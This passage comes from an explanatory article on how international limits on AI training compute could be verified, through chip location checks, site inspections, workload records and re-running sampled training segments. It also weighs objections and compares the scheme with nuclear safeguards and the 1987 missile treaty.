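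**Confirming location.** A computer at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. The check works only if nobody extracts the key and uses it elsewhere.

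Inspectors would visit data centres at short notice, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the declaration. They could also put seals on equipment and check how the machines are connected, since a large training run needs very fast links between chips.

Operators would keep records of each large computing job, because counting chips does not show what they have been used for. Operators could hold the records themselves and give inspectors only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the data. If an operator later changed a record, it would no longer match its fingerprint.

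The records also have to account for all the chips' time. Suppose a site could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, but its declared jobs add up to only 80% of that. The missing fifth might be idle time or an undeclared training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold Anthropic favours.

Shavit's design would have each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, and the operator would have to show which declared job each snapshot came from. If a secret run used 2,900 of a country's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time.

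An operator could hide a forbidden training run by inventing a harmless record of it. To prevent this, developers would save copies of the model throughout training, along with the data used between one copy and the next. Inspectors would pick some of these segments, repeat the training and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.

Checking a declared run would require repeating only a small part of it. If a developer divided a run into 100,000 segments and falsified 1% of them, a random sample of 300 would include a false one about 95% of the time. Repeating 300 segments takes 0.3% of the original compute. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, 1,000 chips could do this in about nine days. But this step tests only declared runs, so it depends on the earlier steps to find undeclared ones.

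### Which parts are ready

| Step | Readiness | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and data centres | The records and satellites exist | A shared register, and a way to trace chips already sold |
| Confirming location | Demonstrated | Chips whose keys can withstand a determined government |
| Inspecting sites | Routine in nuclear and arms control | Any agreement to allow it for AI |
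| Recording workloads | Companies keep logs for their own use | Records that a rival could trust |
| Re-running samples | Demonstrated on small models | Methods for frontier models that also protect secrets |

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates where its chips are, partly from communication delays. The company was responding to concern about smuggling. A treaty would need a stronger version, because the government under inspection might own the chips.

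Repeating a training run can give a different result even if the developer reported it honestly, because chips round off numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, solved this problem for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, detected a range of attempts to misreport a model's training data. Nobody appears to have shown that either method works for a frontier model trained on tens of thousands of chips.

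New security features in chips would probably take the longest. Designers would have to develop them, experts from rival states would have to try to break them, and manufacturers would then have to replace a large stock of older chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes six largely independent approaches, only one of which uses features built into chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as protected whistleblowers.

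As with repeated tests of a model, using several approaches helps only if their errors are independent. If they were independent and each of the six approaches had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. Baker and colleagues caution that researchers have not yet built or thoroughly tested some of the technology.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access can often replace missing technology. If the technology cannot yet show what a chip has been used for, an inspector can be present in the data centre. States could therefore start sooner, but the early agreements would be the most intrusive. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think many kinds of agreement could become verifiable with enough preparation, even assuming that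 powerful states will try to cheat.

### Objections and replies

McCandlish's disclosure strengthened the main objection to compute limits, which is that better algorithms will make them obsolete. If the compute needed to build an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 9,700 next year and 1,100 in three years. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work on thousands of chips, so a violation could soon be too small for those methods to detect. backslashN fears that the computing power monitors can't reach may already be nearly enough for a violation.

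States could lower the threshold every year, but each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection. It would be better to limit all the compute used for AI research, not only the largest single run. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, but still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies use huge amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. A limit on the total would therefore still slow the leading developers, though it would do less to slow a follower who copies methods that others have already discovered.

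A state could also try to evade a limit by leaving some chips off its declaration or dividing the work among many small sites. Splitting the work usually makes training slower and more complicated, and each extra site adds staff who might reveal the project. Factory records would also limit how many new chips a state could hide. These defences work well against a secret project with 29,000 chips but much less well against one with 1,000, particularly because companies have already sold many chips that no international body has tracked.

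Much of the compute that makes a model capable is now spent after pretraining, on reinforcement learning and on letting the finished model reason for longer about each problem. A treaty could count both. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models already include training after pretraining. But reinforcement learning is harder to re-run than pretraining, because the model learns from its own attempts and from software tools whose responses may change. Counting everyday use would be even more intrusive, since inspectors would have to separate AI research from the work of millions of customers without reading either.

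Governments also fear that inspections would expose secrets, a trade-off between transparency and security that has defeated other arms agreements. The usual technical solution is to let inspectors learn only whether a state's declaration is true. A sealed computer inside the host country could re-run a segment of training, report whether the result matches the declaration, and then erase everything else. Researchers have developed similar devices, called information barriers, to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

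The inspecting state would suspect such a computer of always reporting a match, and the host would suspect it of leaking information. One remedy is to build several identical machines together, let the inspectors choose one at random to use, and let them take another apart. This reduces the risk of a trick in one machine, but both sides could still miss a flaw in the shared design. Baker and colleagues add that monitoring needs safeguards against abuse, because a system that can watch all large-scale AI work would give great power to whoever controls it.

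### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Supporters of verification often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Inspectors can measure the material directly, using the characteristic radiation that uranium and plutonium emit, and can take samples to find out how far a state has enriched its uranium. The agency uses a site's earlier stock, deliveries and shipments to calculate how much material should be there, and compares this with what is there. It plans its inspections around amounts that could be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

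Counting chips resembles accounting for nuclear material, and both technologies depend on rare, expensive factories. But chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. Inspectors can weigh the uranium a centrifuge enriches, but a chip produces a model, which is a file that anyone with access can copy or hide on a few disks. Unless someone recorded a chip's work at the time, an inspector who arrives a month later may find no trace of it.

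A threshold for AI compute would also be less stable than one for plutonium. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, so 8 kilograms will matter as much in ten years as it does now. The compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, and nobody knows exactly how much that is. An AI agency would have to revise its thresholds repeatedly, and states would have to reopen negotiations each time.

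Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed its secret weapons programme. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres could also miss work done at undeclared ones.

The IAEA is an imperfect model for the United States and China because its main task is to keep other countries from acquiring weapons that those two already have. A closer model is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Inspectors measured large vehicles leaving the factories, and the Americans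 could use X-ray images to confirm that a container did not hold a banned missile, without seeing the full design of what was inside.

Inspectors could similarly count AI chips as they leave the factory. Both governments would then know how many new chips they had to account for, though not what anyone later did with them.
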